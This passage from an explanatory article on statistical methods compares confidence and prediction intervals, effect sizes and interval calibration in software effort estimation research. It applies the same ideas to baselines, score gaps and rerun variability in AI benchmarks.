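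The verbal labels for A12 are also only conventions. Tawosi and colleagues would call 0.77 a medium effect, since their large effects start at 0.8. *Do Not Take It for Granted* (2022), a comparison of machine-learning libraries for effort estimation, classes anything above 0.75 as large. Both papers say their thresholds are not definitive. Still, the labels added information to the significance tests in the Deep-SE replication. Deep-SE significantly beat the median on four of the original projects, but the effect was negligible on three of them and small on the other.

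In *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016) compared several newer methods with COCOMO-II, a formula from 2000 that combines the length of a program with 22 ratings of the product, the team and the team's way of working. They ranked one group of methods above another only if a resampling test reached 99% confidence and A12 was at least 0.6, a threshold used to filter out small differences. No method ranked above COCOMO-II on any of the four datasets, and they concluded that collecting the right data about a project may matter more than the choice of method.

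Some caution is warranted because Barry Boehm, who created COCOMO, was one of the researchers, and one of the four datasets had been used in building the formula. The filter also had little power to distinguish methods on the smallest dataset, which has 17 projects. COCOMO-II had a median error of 37% there, on a scale where random guessing averages 100%. A method that copied the effort of the project closest in length had a median error of 75%, yet the two received the same rank. The evidence that newer methods failed to outperform COCOMO-II is therefore stronger than the evidence that any of them matched it.

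### Baselines for benchmark scores

SA is easy to apply to multiple-choice benchmarks if error rates replace MAR. With four options per question, random guessing gets 75% of the answers wrong. A model that scores 40% gets 60% wrong, which is only a fifth fewer errors than guessing. Always giving the same answer can be a stronger baseline here too. If "no" is the right answer to 80% of the questions in a yes-or-no test, a model that always answers "no" will score 80%.

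Many benchmarks ask for a number or a working program. Random guessing would score close to zero on these, so beating it shows very little, and people and earlier models are more useful baselines. A human score means little unless the evaluator also reports who took the test, how long they had and what tools they could use. An earlier model serves as the option users already have, as COCOMO-II did for Menzies and colleagues. The Deep-SE case is a good reason to run the earlier model again on the same items, with the same grader, instead of copying its score from an old report.

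### The size of a gap between two models

Raising accuracy from 94% to 95% removes a sixth of the errors, while raising it from 50% to 51% removes only a fiftieth, though both are gains of one percentage point. Someone who has to find and correct every wrong answer has ten fewer to deal with per thousand questions in either case. The share of errors removed matters more when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. If each of 20 independent steps succeeds 94% of the time, the whole task succeeds 29% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

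The share of errors removed can exaggerate an improvement when accuracy is already close to 100%. A model that goes from 99.8% to 99.9% on 1,000 questions has halved its errors by getting one more question right.

Standardised effect sizes are even easier to misread, for the same reason as in the Desharnais example. Suppose two models average 94% and 95% over many runs of the same benchmark, and each model's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.2 points. Dividing the one-point gap by 0.2 gives an effect size of 5, far above Cohen's threshold for a large effect. Dividing it instead by the standard deviation of scores on individual questions, which are each 0 or 1 and vary by about 23 points, gives a negligible 0.04. A12 changes just as much, from almost exactly 1 when comparing whole runs, because practically every run of the better model beats every run of the other, to 0.505 when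 comparing single answers.

The effect size of 5 shows that the models would almost certainly rank in the same order if the same test were repeated. It doesn't show that they would do so on new questions, and more runs on the old questions can't show that either, just as more splits could not add projects to the Desharnais dataset. It also doesn't show that the gap matters, because, as Krishnamachari points out, any nonzero difference becomes statistically significant with enough repetitions.

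To judge whether a gap between two models matters, a user can decide on the smallest worthwhile gain before looking at the scores. Suppose a company needs a gain of at least two points to justify the cost of changing models. If the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 1.4 points, the new model is probably better, but the company should keep the old one because the gain is too small.

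## Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

The company in the last example based its decision on a 95% confidence interval. That was suitable because a company that asks a model many questions mostly cares about the average gain. Someone who wants to predict how the next project or run will turn out needs a prediction interval, which is usually much wider.

### The average and the next result

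A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true mean error of an estimation method. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 90% confidence interval each time, about 90% of those intervals would contain the true mean. A prediction interval is a range for a single result that has not been observed yet. If the researchers also calculated a 90% prediction interval in each study and then collected one more result, that result would fall within the interval about 90% of the time.

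The formulas differ by a single term. Suppose a study has n independent results from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The study's own mean, x̄, varies around μ with a variance of σ²/n. The next result also varies around μ, with a variance of σ². The two are independent, so their variances add up, and the gap between x̄ and the next result has a variance of σ² + σ²/n, or σ²(1 + 1/n). Researchers rarely know σ, so they use the standard deviation of their sample, s. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, the intervals are:

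confidence interval for the mean: x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n)

prediction interval for the next result: x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the error in estimating s. For a 95% interval, it is 2.78 with five results and approaches 1.96 as the number of results grows.

The prediction interval is √(n + 1) times as wide as the confidence interval. As n grows, 1/n approaches zero and the confidence interval shrinks towards a point. The prediction interval shrinks only towards about 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, because the 1 in √(1 + 1/n), which represents the spread of single results, stays the same.

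For a forecast of the average of the next m results, the term under the square root is 1/m + 1/n. The interval is the ordinary prediction interval when m = 1, and it approaches the confidence interval as m grows.

Readers easily confuse the two intervals. Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments for *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* and found that even experts confuse the precision of an average with the predictability of individual outcomes. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) reports experiments in which people who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment, and offered to pay more for it, compared with people who saw 95% prediction intervals.

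### An interval from past errors

*An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2003) proposes basing the interval for a new project on how far earlier estimates differed from the actual effort. An older rule of thumb from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory gave every project the same range at a given stage, such as half to double the estimate once the requirements were written. Jørgensen and Sjøberg wanted a range that reflected an organisation's own record and worked for any kind of estimate, including an expert's.

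They measured each past error as balanced relative error (BRE):

BRE = (actual − estimate) / the smaller of actual and estimate

The sign of the BRE shows the direction of the error. A task that takes three times its estimate has a BRE of 2, and one that takes a third of its estimate has a BRE of −2. The mean BRE therefore measures bias and the standard deviation of BRE measures spread, whereas MRE mixes the two.

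Their main example was a dataset of 145 software development tasks with a mean BRE of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.51. With a t value of 1.655 for a 90% interval and 145 results, the prediction interval runs from −0.94 to 0.74. The confidence interval for the mean runs from about −0.17 to −0.03, which is a twelfth as wide. The estimates were therefore almost certainly slightly too high on average, but the estimate for the next task could still be far too high or far too low.

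Jørgensen and Sjøberg also used a simpler method that doesn't assume the values follow a bell curve. They sorted the past BRE values, cut off the lowest and highest 5%, and used the remaining range as the 90% prediction interval. With 100 past tasks, the limits are the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest values. For the 145 tasks, this percentile method gave an interval of −0.76 to 0.51.

The limit in hours is the new estimate divided by (1 − BRE) if the BRE limit is negative, or multiplied by (1 + BRE) if it is positive. For an estimate of 1,000 hours, the lower percentile limit is 1,000/1.76, or 568 hours, and the upper limit is 1,000 × 1.51, or 1,510 hours.

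| 90% interval | BRE | Hours, for an estimate of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the mean | −0.17 to −0.03 | 855 to 971 |
| Prediction interval, bell curve | −0.94 to 0.74 | 515 to 1,740 |
| Prediction interval, percentiles | −0.76 to 0.51 | 568 to 1,510 |

A manager who mistook the first row for a forecast would promise to finish within 971 hours, even though taking 1,500 hours would not be unusual. The percentile interval is narrower than the bell-curve interval here because a few very large errors raise the standard deviation, while the percentile interval does not depend on how far out the extreme 10% of errors lie. Jørgensen and Sjøberg note that the percentile interval can be wider with other data.

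### The test on the 145 tasks

The percentile interval is constructed to contain about 90% of the 145 tasks, so that coverage isn't evidence that the method works. To test the method, Jørgensen and Sjøberg sorted the tasks into four groups by size and estimation method, then left out each task in turn and built its interval from the other tasks in its group. They counted how often the intervals contained the actual effort (the hit rate) and measured each interval's width as a multiple of the estimate.

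| Method | Hit rate at 60% | Median width at 60% | Hit rate at 90% | Median width at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles | 58% | 0.30 | 85% | 0.82 |
| Bell curve | 81% | 0.59 | 94% | 1.09 |

The percentile method was clearly better at the 60% level. The bell-curve intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because a few huge errors inflated the standard deviation in three of the four groups.

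At the 90% level, the two methods are closer to evenly matched. With 145 tasks, the observed hit rate of a method whose true rate is 90% would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The percentile method's hit rate was 5 points below 90% and the bell curve's was 4 points above, so the percentile method's intervals were narrower partly because they allowed more misses. A manager who must not run out of money might well prefer the wider intervals.

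Jørgensen and Sjøberg also tried a more cautious method based on Chebyshev's inequality, which states that at least 75% of any distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean. A stricter version raises this to 89% for symmetric distributions with a single peak. Intervals of two standard deviations hit 94% of the tasks, which is above both minimums, with a median width of 1.27. However, they were more than 50% wider than the percentile method's intervals.

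The percentile method also needs at least 19 past cases to reach 90% coverage. If the next case comes from the same source as n earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the errors are sorted, so it falls between the smallest and largest earlier errors with a probability of (n − 1)/(n + 1). With nine past cases, even an interval that covers the whole range of past errors has only an 80% chance of including the next one. One of the four groups had only 16 tasks, so at most 14 of them (87.5%) could have fallen within the range of the others, which accounts for a little of the shortfall.

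### Regression and bootstrap intervals

An estimation formula can supply its own prediction interval. Jørgensen and Sjøberg fitted a line to the logarithms of effort and size, with size measured as the lines of code that a task added, changed or deleted. For a new task of size x₀ (on the log scale), the interval around the line's estimate ŷ is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of past tasks from the line. The new last term widens the interval for tasks much larger or smaller than average, because an error in the line's slope shifts the prediction more for those tasks.

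Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested the regression interval on five tasks, starting with ten earlier tasks to fit the line, and compared it with an interval based on the same formula's past BRE. Both kinds of 90% interval contained the actual effort for four of the five tasks and missed the same one, which took 120 hours when the formula had estimated about 20. But the regression intervals were far wider. The reported median widths are 6.0 and 1.6 times the estimate, although the individual intervals in the paper's appendix give medians of about 4.7 and 1.7. For one task that took 24 hours and had an estimate of 41, the regression interval ran from 8 to 200 hours and the past-error interval from 5 to 73.

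Five tasks are too few to show whether either method reaches 90%, and Jørgensen and Sjøberg offer the experiment only as an illustration. The past-error intervals were based on so few earlier tasks that, by the sorting argument above, their hit rate should be below 90%. The width of the regression intervals was at least partly justified, because ten tasks can reveal little about a formula.

The bootstrap doesn't use the formula or assume a bell curve. A computer draws many new samples from the past projects, with replacement, so some projects appear several times in a sample and others not at all. It repeats the calculation on each sample and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Recording the mean of each sample gives a confidence interval for the mean. To get a prediction interval, the researcher also has to let the outcome of a single project vary.

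In 2000, Angelis and Stamelos used the bootstrap to put intervals around estimates by analogy and concluded that these were better than regression intervals. According to Jørgensen and Sjøberg, however, the analogy intervals were prediction intervals for a new project, while the regression intervals were confidence intervals for mean effort, which should not be expected to contain the effort of most individual projects. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg reanalysed the data with prediction intervals for both methods, the two performed about equally well. *Comments on ‘A Simulation Tool for Efficient Analogy Based Cost Estimation’* (Jørgensen, 2002) responded to Angelis and Stamelos's paper in the journal that had published it, and a reply followed that December.

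The terms were still being confused after this exchange. Braga, Oliveira and Meira (2007), in *Software Effort Estimation using Machine Learning Techniques with Robust Confidence Intervals*, called a range around the effort of a new project a "confidence interval". Bayley and Falessi (2018), in *Optimizing Prediction Intervals by Tuning Random Forest via Meta-Validation*, read the 2000 paper in much the same way as Jørgensen and Sjøberg, as using the term "confidence intervals" for what seemed to be prediction intervals.

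Intervals of either kind also remained uncommon. Researchers had known how to attach a range to an estimate since at least 2003, but most papers still compared single figures. Holm (2011) notes in *Construction and evaluation of a tool for quantifying uncertainty* that only 25 of the 304 papers in Jørgensen and Shepperd's review discussed how to assess uncertainty. Seven years later, Bayley and Falessi still found "very few studies" in software research that used intervals from a model.

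Bayley and Falessi's results are a reason to check such intervals before trusting them. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and its default settings often gave intervals with too low a hit rate. However, their standard was strict. In one example, 106 of 119 intervals at the 90% level contained the actual number of defects in a software release. They classed this as unreliable, though two more hits would have met the standard.

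### Answers, runs and months of use

A prediction interval is almost useless for a single right-or-wrong benchmark item. If a model gets 70% of items right, a 90% prediction interval for the next item has to include both "right" and "wrong", and the bell-curve formula would give a range from −5% to 145%. It is more informative to say that the model has a 70% chance of being right. Intervals for single answers make more sense when the grader uses a continuous scale, such as one for the quality of a summary. *PIE* (2025) describes a method that predicts a score range for a single generated text from earlier inputs, outputs and their scores.

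Prediction intervals are more useful for larger units, such as a complete run. Suppose five runs of a model on the same benchmark score 70, 72, 68, 71 and 69. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 1.58. With t = 2.776, the 95% intervals are:

confidence interval: 70 ± 2.776 × 1.58 × √(1/5) = 70 ± 2.0

prediction interval: 70 ± 2.776 × 1.58 × √(1 + 1/5) = 70 ± 4.8

If another laboratory runs the same test and gets 66, its result is compatible with the published 70 ± 2.0, because 66 is well within the prediction interval of 65.2 to 74.8. If the laboratory compares 66 only with the confidence interval, it may suspect that the published result was wrong. With 20 runs and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to ±0.7 and the prediction interval only to ±3.4.

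The spread in this example is realistic for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found standard deviations above 1.5 points between benchmark scores, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Many published scores come from one run of a benchmark, and a standard deviation cannot be calculated from one score. If 1.5 points is about right for such a score, setting n = 1 in the formula gives 1.96 × 1.5 × √2, so a repeat could differ from the published score by about 4.2 points in either direction.

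Other agents vary less. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent had a mean of 67.28 on a 100-point quality index and a standard deviation of 0.94, which gives a confidence interval of ±1.2 and a prediction interval of ±2.9.

With three runs, the formula can produce ranges too wide to be useful. The best agent in *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, scored 34.6, 32.7 and 40.2. Its 95% prediction interval runs from about 17 to 55, mostly because a standard deviation estimated from three results is so uncertain that t is 4.3. The paper gives three runs for each of eight agents, so an evaluator can get a narrower interval by pooling them. If all eight agents vary by the same amount, their combined standard deviation is about 2.4 points and the prediction interval for each agent is ±6 points. The individual standard deviations range from 0.55 to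 3.87, but with only three runs per agent, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

Assuming a bell curve can also mislead. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, reports a mean of 90.82% and a standard deviation of 1.79 over five runs on 50 tasks. The formula gives a prediction interval of 85.4% to 96.3%. But on 48 of the tasks, the agent's score was the same in every run, and the published figures fit only one pattern: four runs at 91.62% and one at 87.62%, in which the agent failed both of the other tasks. To score 96%, the agent would have to do better on tasks where it fell short in all five runs. Most of the upper half of the interval is therefore unrealistic, though the lower half is a reasonable warning that a run could score below the mean.

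The formula for the next m results applies to a month of use. Say a model gets 70% right on 400 benchmark items, and a company will ask it 1,000 similar questions next month. The standard error for next month's accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)), or 2.7 points, so the 95% prediction interval is about 70% ± 5. For somebody who asks only 50 questions, it is about 70% ± 13. Holm found the same pattern in effort data when he used one company's past errors to simulate 16 hours of estimated work divided into different numbers of tasks. The width of the 90% interval fell from 1.81 times the estimate with two tasks to 0.55 times with 32, because overruns and underruns partly cancelled out. This narrowing depends on the errors being independent. If one misunderstanding spoils a whole batch of tasks or answers, the errors add up instead.

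For a prediction interval, n has to be the number of samples of whatever is being predicted, such as runs, prompts or task families. Five runs with one prompt can be used to predict the score of a sixth run with that prompt. To predict the score with a new prompt, an evaluator needs scores from several prompts and the standard deviation between them, and n is the number of prompts. Predicting the score on a new family of tasks requires scores from several families. A benchmark with 10,000 items in five families has an n of five for this purpose, so its prediction interval will be wide.

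### Scores on benchmarks nobody has run

Some recent work predicts a model's score on a benchmark before anyone runs it. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used results from 285 open models on 12 benchmarks. Its method represents each family of models by a few hidden skills and adds the effects of model size and training data. To get an interval, it simulates many possible scores, varying both the fitted quantities and the score itself, and uses percentiles of those scores as the limits. The simulated scores come from a distribution between 0 and 1, so the limits can't fall outside that range.

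They withheld ten models from the fit, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and nearly all of the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual scores. The intervals' width came mainly from the spread of scores around the fitted pattern and much less from error in fitting it. These two sources correspond to the 1 and the 1/n in the simple formula, so adding more models of the same kind would not narrow the intervals much. The test was fairly easy because the data used for the fit included smaller models from the same families.

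Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the table empty, and built a system called BenchPress to fill the gaps. Its predictions missed by a median of 4.6 points, but its 90% prediction intervals were about 27 points wide. The intervals are this wide because half of the predictions miss by more than the median, and a 90% interval has to allow for most of those misses. The intervals are conformal, which means that their width is based on how far the system missed on known scores it had not used, much as Jørgensen and Sjøberg based theirs on past estimates.

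A 27-point interval can help a laboratory decide whether an expensive benchmark is worth running, but comparing models that are a few points apart still requires measured scores. BenchPress also rates the risk of each prediction, and the fifth it rated safest were off by a median of only 1.8 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also simulated real use by predicting each of 27 models' scores from only older models' scores and a few of its own known scores. The median miss fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure is too low because they counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. One model had only 21 scores, and ten of them were counted as perfect, so its "median" miss of 0.5 points was roughly the smallest miss among the other 11.

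Prediction is harder still when the benchmark is new and has no scores yet. In a pilot study in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 accuracy scores from written descriptions of the tests. They missed by 19.6 points on average, only slightly better than always guessing the mean, which missed by 21.7. A realistic interval around predictions like these would cover much of the scale.

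### When the past is a poor guide

Every prediction interval here depends on the next case resembling the earlier ones. Jørgensen and Sjøberg say their method works if a manager can identify past projects whose estimation errors will be similar to those on the new project. They suggest adjusting the interval when there is reason to expect a change. For example, if a team has corrected its habit of estimating too high, the manager can centre the BRE interval on zero. The manager has to know about a change in advance to make such an adjustment.

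Holm's field test used task records from three companies working on a large public-sector project in Norway. For each company, he found a lower and an upper multiple of the total estimate that would have captured the actual effort in 90% of the early iterations (short rounds of development), then applied the same multiples to the later ones. The intervals contained the actual effort in 12 of 13 later iterations at the first company and 20 of 21 at the second, but only 6 of 14 at the third. The third company's tasks took 103% of their estimates on average in the early period and 90% in the later one. Its range, from 82% to 116% of the estimate, was also the narrowest of the three, so it left little room for such a shift.

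A second method did better for that company, with intervals that contained the actual value in 11 of 14 iterations. It simulated each iteration from past errors on single tasks and added every finished iteration to the record before predicting the next. Its intervals were also wider, so the improvement may not be due entirely to updating.

In AI evaluation, future results may not resemble past ones for many reasons. A provider may update a model without changing its name, benchmark questions may end up in the training data, or users may ask about things the benchmark never covered. In each case, running the old test more times would narrow the interval without making it more accurate. The age of the data alone can also reduce accuracy. BenchPress predicted the newest third of its models less accurately when Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained it on the oldest third than when they trained it on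 the middle third.

The direction of the misses can reveal such a change. With Holm's second method, every iteration that fell outside its interval took less time than the lower limit. If the intervals had only been too narrow, some iterations would probably have taken longer than the upper limit.

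## Whether stated intervals hold

Few software teams calculate intervals from their past errors. Usually a developer or project leader names a minimum and a maximum number of hours, sometimes with a confidence level such as 90%. One miss doesn't show that such a range was wrong, since even sound 90% intervals miss one time in ten. Researchers therefore collect many ranges and count how many contained the actual effort.

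### Hit rate and width

The hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the actual value. People who say they are 90% confident in their intervals but have a hit rate of 60% are overconfident.

A high hit rate is easy to get, because a range from zero to a million hours practically always contains the actual effort. An estimator who knows nothing about the tasks can even hit exactly 90%, by giving nine enormous ranges for every tiny one. Researchers therefore also measure relative width:

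relative width = (maximum − minimum) / estimate

For a task estimated at 100 hours, a range of 80 to 130 hours has a relative width of 0.5. If two people have the same hit rate, the one with the narrower ranges is more useful to a planner.

### How often the ranges held

Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004), in *Better Sure than Safe?*, examined more than 100 projects at six software organisations. About 30% of the projects had minimum and maximum hours for individual activities, but only three had recorded the actual hours in a form that allowed comparison. In those three, the hit rates (the share of activities whose actual hours fell within the range) were 33%, 44% and 21%, or 16 of 49 activities in all. The developers had not stated a numerical confidence level, but the understanding was that effort outside the range should be very unlikely. In 13 student projects with a stated confidence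 level of 90%, the average hit rate was 62%.

The students' ranges were about twice as wide (1.1 times the estimate on average, against 0.5), which probably explains part of their better hit rate. To reach a 90% hit rate, one of the industrial projects would have needed ranges averaging about 3.0 times the estimate instead of 0.35. A manager who looked only at the totals might have missed the problem, because the three projects' total effort estimates were off by just 6% to 15%.

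In a second study, the same researchers paid a company to have 20 of its professionals estimate a project it had already finished. The project had taken about 2,400 hours, which the participants didn't know. All 20 estimated less than that, and only two of their 90% ranges contained the actual effort. One developer's range was 110 to 400 hours. The participants then agreed on estimates in five teams of four, and two of the teams' ranges contained the actual effort. The teams did better because their estimates were higher, not because their ranges were relatively wider.

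Only two of the 20 ranges contained the outcome, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers compared all 20 with a single project. If that project ran into unusual trouble, the ranges would tend to miss together. The project's leader recalled no exceptional problems, but the company's original estimate of 1,240 hours had also been far too low.

Both individual intervals that contained the actual effort came from engagement managers, who deal with contracts and customers, rather than from the developers or project managers, who knew more about the programming. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the developers divided the work into detailed parts and forgot some of them. There were only five people in each role, so this is weak evidence of a difference between roles.

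### Confidence levels that made little difference

A 99% range should be much wider than a 50% range for the same task. To test whether people follow this rule, Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students in four groups to estimate the same programming task, with a different confidence level for each group. The last column of the table shows how wide the ranges should have been if a width of 0.8 was right for the 50% level and effort followed a normal distribution.

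| Confidence level | Median relative width | Expected width |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Each student saw only one confidence level. The researchers think most people would give a wider range for 99% than for 50% if asked for both.

Experienced developers behaved similarly. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen asked 62 of them to estimate a small project. The median interval width was 0.44 among those who had to be 98% confident and 0.40 among those who had to be 80% confident. Records of past errors suggested that a 98% interval should be about 2.5 times as wide as an 80% interval. With about 31 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.26 in both, a difference that large was very unlikely to go undetected.

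Jørgensen concludes that people give narrow ranges because they ignore the confidence level, not because they are overconfident. An older experiment by Connolly and Dean fits this explanation. Their student programmers' 98% ranges had a hit rate of about 60%, almost the same as the 62% for 90% ranges in the student projects. But ignoring the confidence level can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why the ranges are narrow rather than wide.

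### Feedback and calculated intervals

Practice with immediate feedback makes stated ranges more reliable, but slowly. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, summarise an experiment in which 12 professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 maintenance tasks and learned the actual hours after each one. Their ranges included the actual hours 64% of the time on the first ten tasks, 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten.

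Jørgensen and Sjøberg compared people's own ranges with calculated ones in the same experiment that tested the regression interval. They asked 13 professionals to estimate ten tasks in sequence, with feedback after each, and counted only the last five. They also calculated percentile intervals from each person's earlier errors.

| Method | Stated level | Hit rate | Median relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
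| Professionals' own ranges | 90% | 68% | 1.3 |
| Percentiles of past errors | 90% | 82% | 2.8 |
| Percentiles of past errors | 73% | 68% | 1.7 |
| Regression | 90% | 80% | 6.0 |

The professionals' ranges were too narrow to reach a 90% hit rate, but they still contained useful information. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg lowered the confidence level of the percentile intervals until their hit rate was also 68%, the professionals' ranges were narrower, at 1.3 against 1.7.

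These figures are very uncertain, because even the 65 human ranges all concern the same five tasks. The percentile intervals used five to nine past errors per person, so by the sorting argument in the previous section, they should have contained the actual value at most 67% to 80% of the time. They contained it 82% of the time, perhaps because the last five tasks were easier to estimate than the earlier ones.

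### Why people give narrow ranges

One proposed cause is anchoring, which means staying too close to a number one already has in mind. Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest that people start from their estimate and don't move far enough from it when they choose a minimum and maximum. None of these experiments separated anchoring from the other possible causes.

There is better evidence that feedback is missing, since only three of the 100 or more industrial projects had the records needed to check whether the ranges held. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races are among the few groups known to avoid overconfidence. All three make many similar predictions and soon learn the results.

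People can recall how far past estimates missed and still give ranges that are too narrow. Jørgensen and Moløkken had 19 teams estimate the effort for a web project and give a range that was "almost sure" to contain the actual effort. Nine of the teams first had to recall how far similar projects had missed their estimates. These teams set higher minimums than the others (88% of the estimate on average, against 71%) but about the same maximums (146% against 150%). They recalled that 34% of similar projects had overrun by more than 50%, so about a third of those projects would have exceeded the typical maximum.

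Narrow ranges also make people look skilled. One developer told researchers that a very wide range would suggest "a total lack of competence". To see whether managers think this way, Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 professionals the records of two invented developers who had both given 90% ranges for the same five tasks. One gave narrow ranges, which contained the actual effort for three tasks, and the other gave much wider ranges, which contained it for four. Thirty-five of the 37 preferred the developer with the narrow ranges.

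That choice is easier to defend than the researchers suggest. The wide ranges were about 2.5 times as wide as the narrow ones but gained only one extra hit, and five tasks are too few to estimate anyone's true hit rate well. The second half of the study was a cleaner test because both developers gave identical ranges and hit three out of five, but one claimed to be 90% confident and the other 60%. Fifteen people preferred the developer who claimed 90% and 14 preferred the one who claimed 60%, although 23 thought the latter knew more about the uncertainty and only three thought the former did.

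In *The Use of Precision of Software Development Effort Estimates to Communicate Uncertainty*, Jørgensen asked 236 developers and project managers to compare four invented developers who had estimated the same project at 1,020 hours, 1,000 hours, 900 to 1,100 hours and 500 to 1,500 hours. Most participants (74%) thought the developer who gave 900 to 1,100 hours was the most competent, and 55% thought the one who gave 500 to 1,500 was the least competent. Jørgensen then told one group that the project had taken 800 hours and the other that it had taken 1,200. Both figures are outside the narrow range and inside the wide one, but 69% of the first group and 55% of the second still called the narrow range the most accurate.

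Whether they were wrong depends on the confidence level, which the question didn't state. Forecasters often use the interval score, which combines width and misses (lower is better):

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance between the actual value and the interval

The distance is zero for a hit, and α is the share of misses that the confidence level allows, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval. The narrow range missed by 100 hours. As a 90% interval, it scores 200 + 20 × 100 = 2,200, which is much worse than the wide range's 1,000. As a 50% interval, it scores 200 + 4 × 100 = 600, which is better. The narrow range scores better than the wide one at any confidence level below 75%.

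### Asking for the probability of a given range

If people choose ranges badly, a manager can choose the range and ask how likely it is to contain the actual effort. *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* (Jørgensen, 2004) reports that a second group in the 30-task feedback experiment answered this kind of question. After estimating each task, they gave the probability that it would take between half and double their estimate.

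| Tasks | Hit rate of own 90% ranges | Hit rate of fixed ranges | Average probability given for fixed ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| 1–10 | 64% | 67% | 73% |
| 11–20 | 70% | 69% | 71% |
| 21–30 | 81% | 73% | 71% |

The second group's probabilities were close to its hit rates from the start. Its hit rate rose from 67% to 73% over the 30 tasks. Because the ranges always ran from half to double the estimate, the rise must have come from more accurate estimates or easier tasks. The same change may account for some of the first group's improvement.

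Jørgensen then tried both ways of asking on 70 real projects at two Norwegian companies, which assigned them at random. On 47 projects, the estimators gave their own 90% ranges, and the actual effort fell inside 74% of them. On the other 23, they said how likely the project was to take more than half the estimated effort and how likely it was to take less than double. Their average confidence was 88%, and the actual effort fell between those limits on 87% of the projects.

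The second group's ranges may not have held any more often than the first group's. If the 87% counts all 46 answers separately, six were wrong, each about a different project, since no project can take both less than half and more than double its estimate. So 17 of the 23 projects, or 74%, took between half and double their estimates, the same hit rate as in the first group. The first group had claimed 90% confidence, whereas the second group's two answers of 88% imply only 76% for the whole range. On this reading, the new question made people's confidence more realistic without improving the hit rate.

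Jørgensen offers two reasons why this might work. First, people can more easily remember how many past projects took twice their estimate than work out the size of overrun that only a tenth of projects exceeded. Second, when somebody else has chosen the range, its width doesn't reflect on the estimator's skill.

In his 2019 paper, Jørgensen converted the second group's answers from the 30-task experiment into 90% intervals. The hit rate of these intervals was 2 percentage points below 90%, compared with 24 points below for people who chose their own ranges, one of whom had a hit rate of only 10%. But the converted intervals were wider, at 1.38 times their midpoint compared with 1.12 for the self-chosen ranges. Neither group was good at identifying its least certain estimates. The second group did slightly better on a score that combines hits and narrowness (3.92 against 4.28, where lower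 is better).

For *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen hired five students and ten professionals to complete real programming tasks. Before each task, participants gave the probability that the actual effort would fall within each of three fixed ranges. For the range within 10% of the estimate, the professionals gave an average probability of 56% on the first three tasks, but the actual effort fell within it only 7% of the time. On the last two tasks, they gave 62%, and the actual effort fell within the range 35% of the time. Their confidence had not fallen, so the gap narrowed only because their estimates had improved.

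On the first three tasks, the professionals were overconfident even about the widest range, half to double the estimate. They put the chance that actual effort would fall within it at 94%, but it did so 60% of the time. The students were nearly right about this range but remained overconfident about the narrowest one. Some participants counted near misses as hits and dismissed very large overruns as exceptions, which limits what people can learn from feedback.

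### Reruns as a test of benchmark intervals

The same check would work for AI benchmarks. Independent teams could rerun many tests whose scores were published with intervals and count how often the new score falls within the old interval. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count.

How often a rerun's score should fall inside a stated interval depends on the type of interval. A 95% confidence interval is supposed to contain the true average, but the rerun's score also varies around that average. If the original and rerun scores are independent and equally noisy, the difference between them has a standard deviation √2 times that of either score. A sound 95% confidence interval should therefore contain the rerun's score only about 83% of the time, while a 95% prediction interval should contain it 95% of the time.

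The count would also depend on whether the rerun used the same questions, because the same published interval could be too narrow for new questions and too wide for repeated ones. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) examined the interval that results from pooling repeated answers to coding problems as if they were all independent. On one benchmark, it was about half the right width for new problems and twice the right width for the same problems. A 95% interval contains the true average about 67% of the time if it is half the right width, and practically always if it is double.

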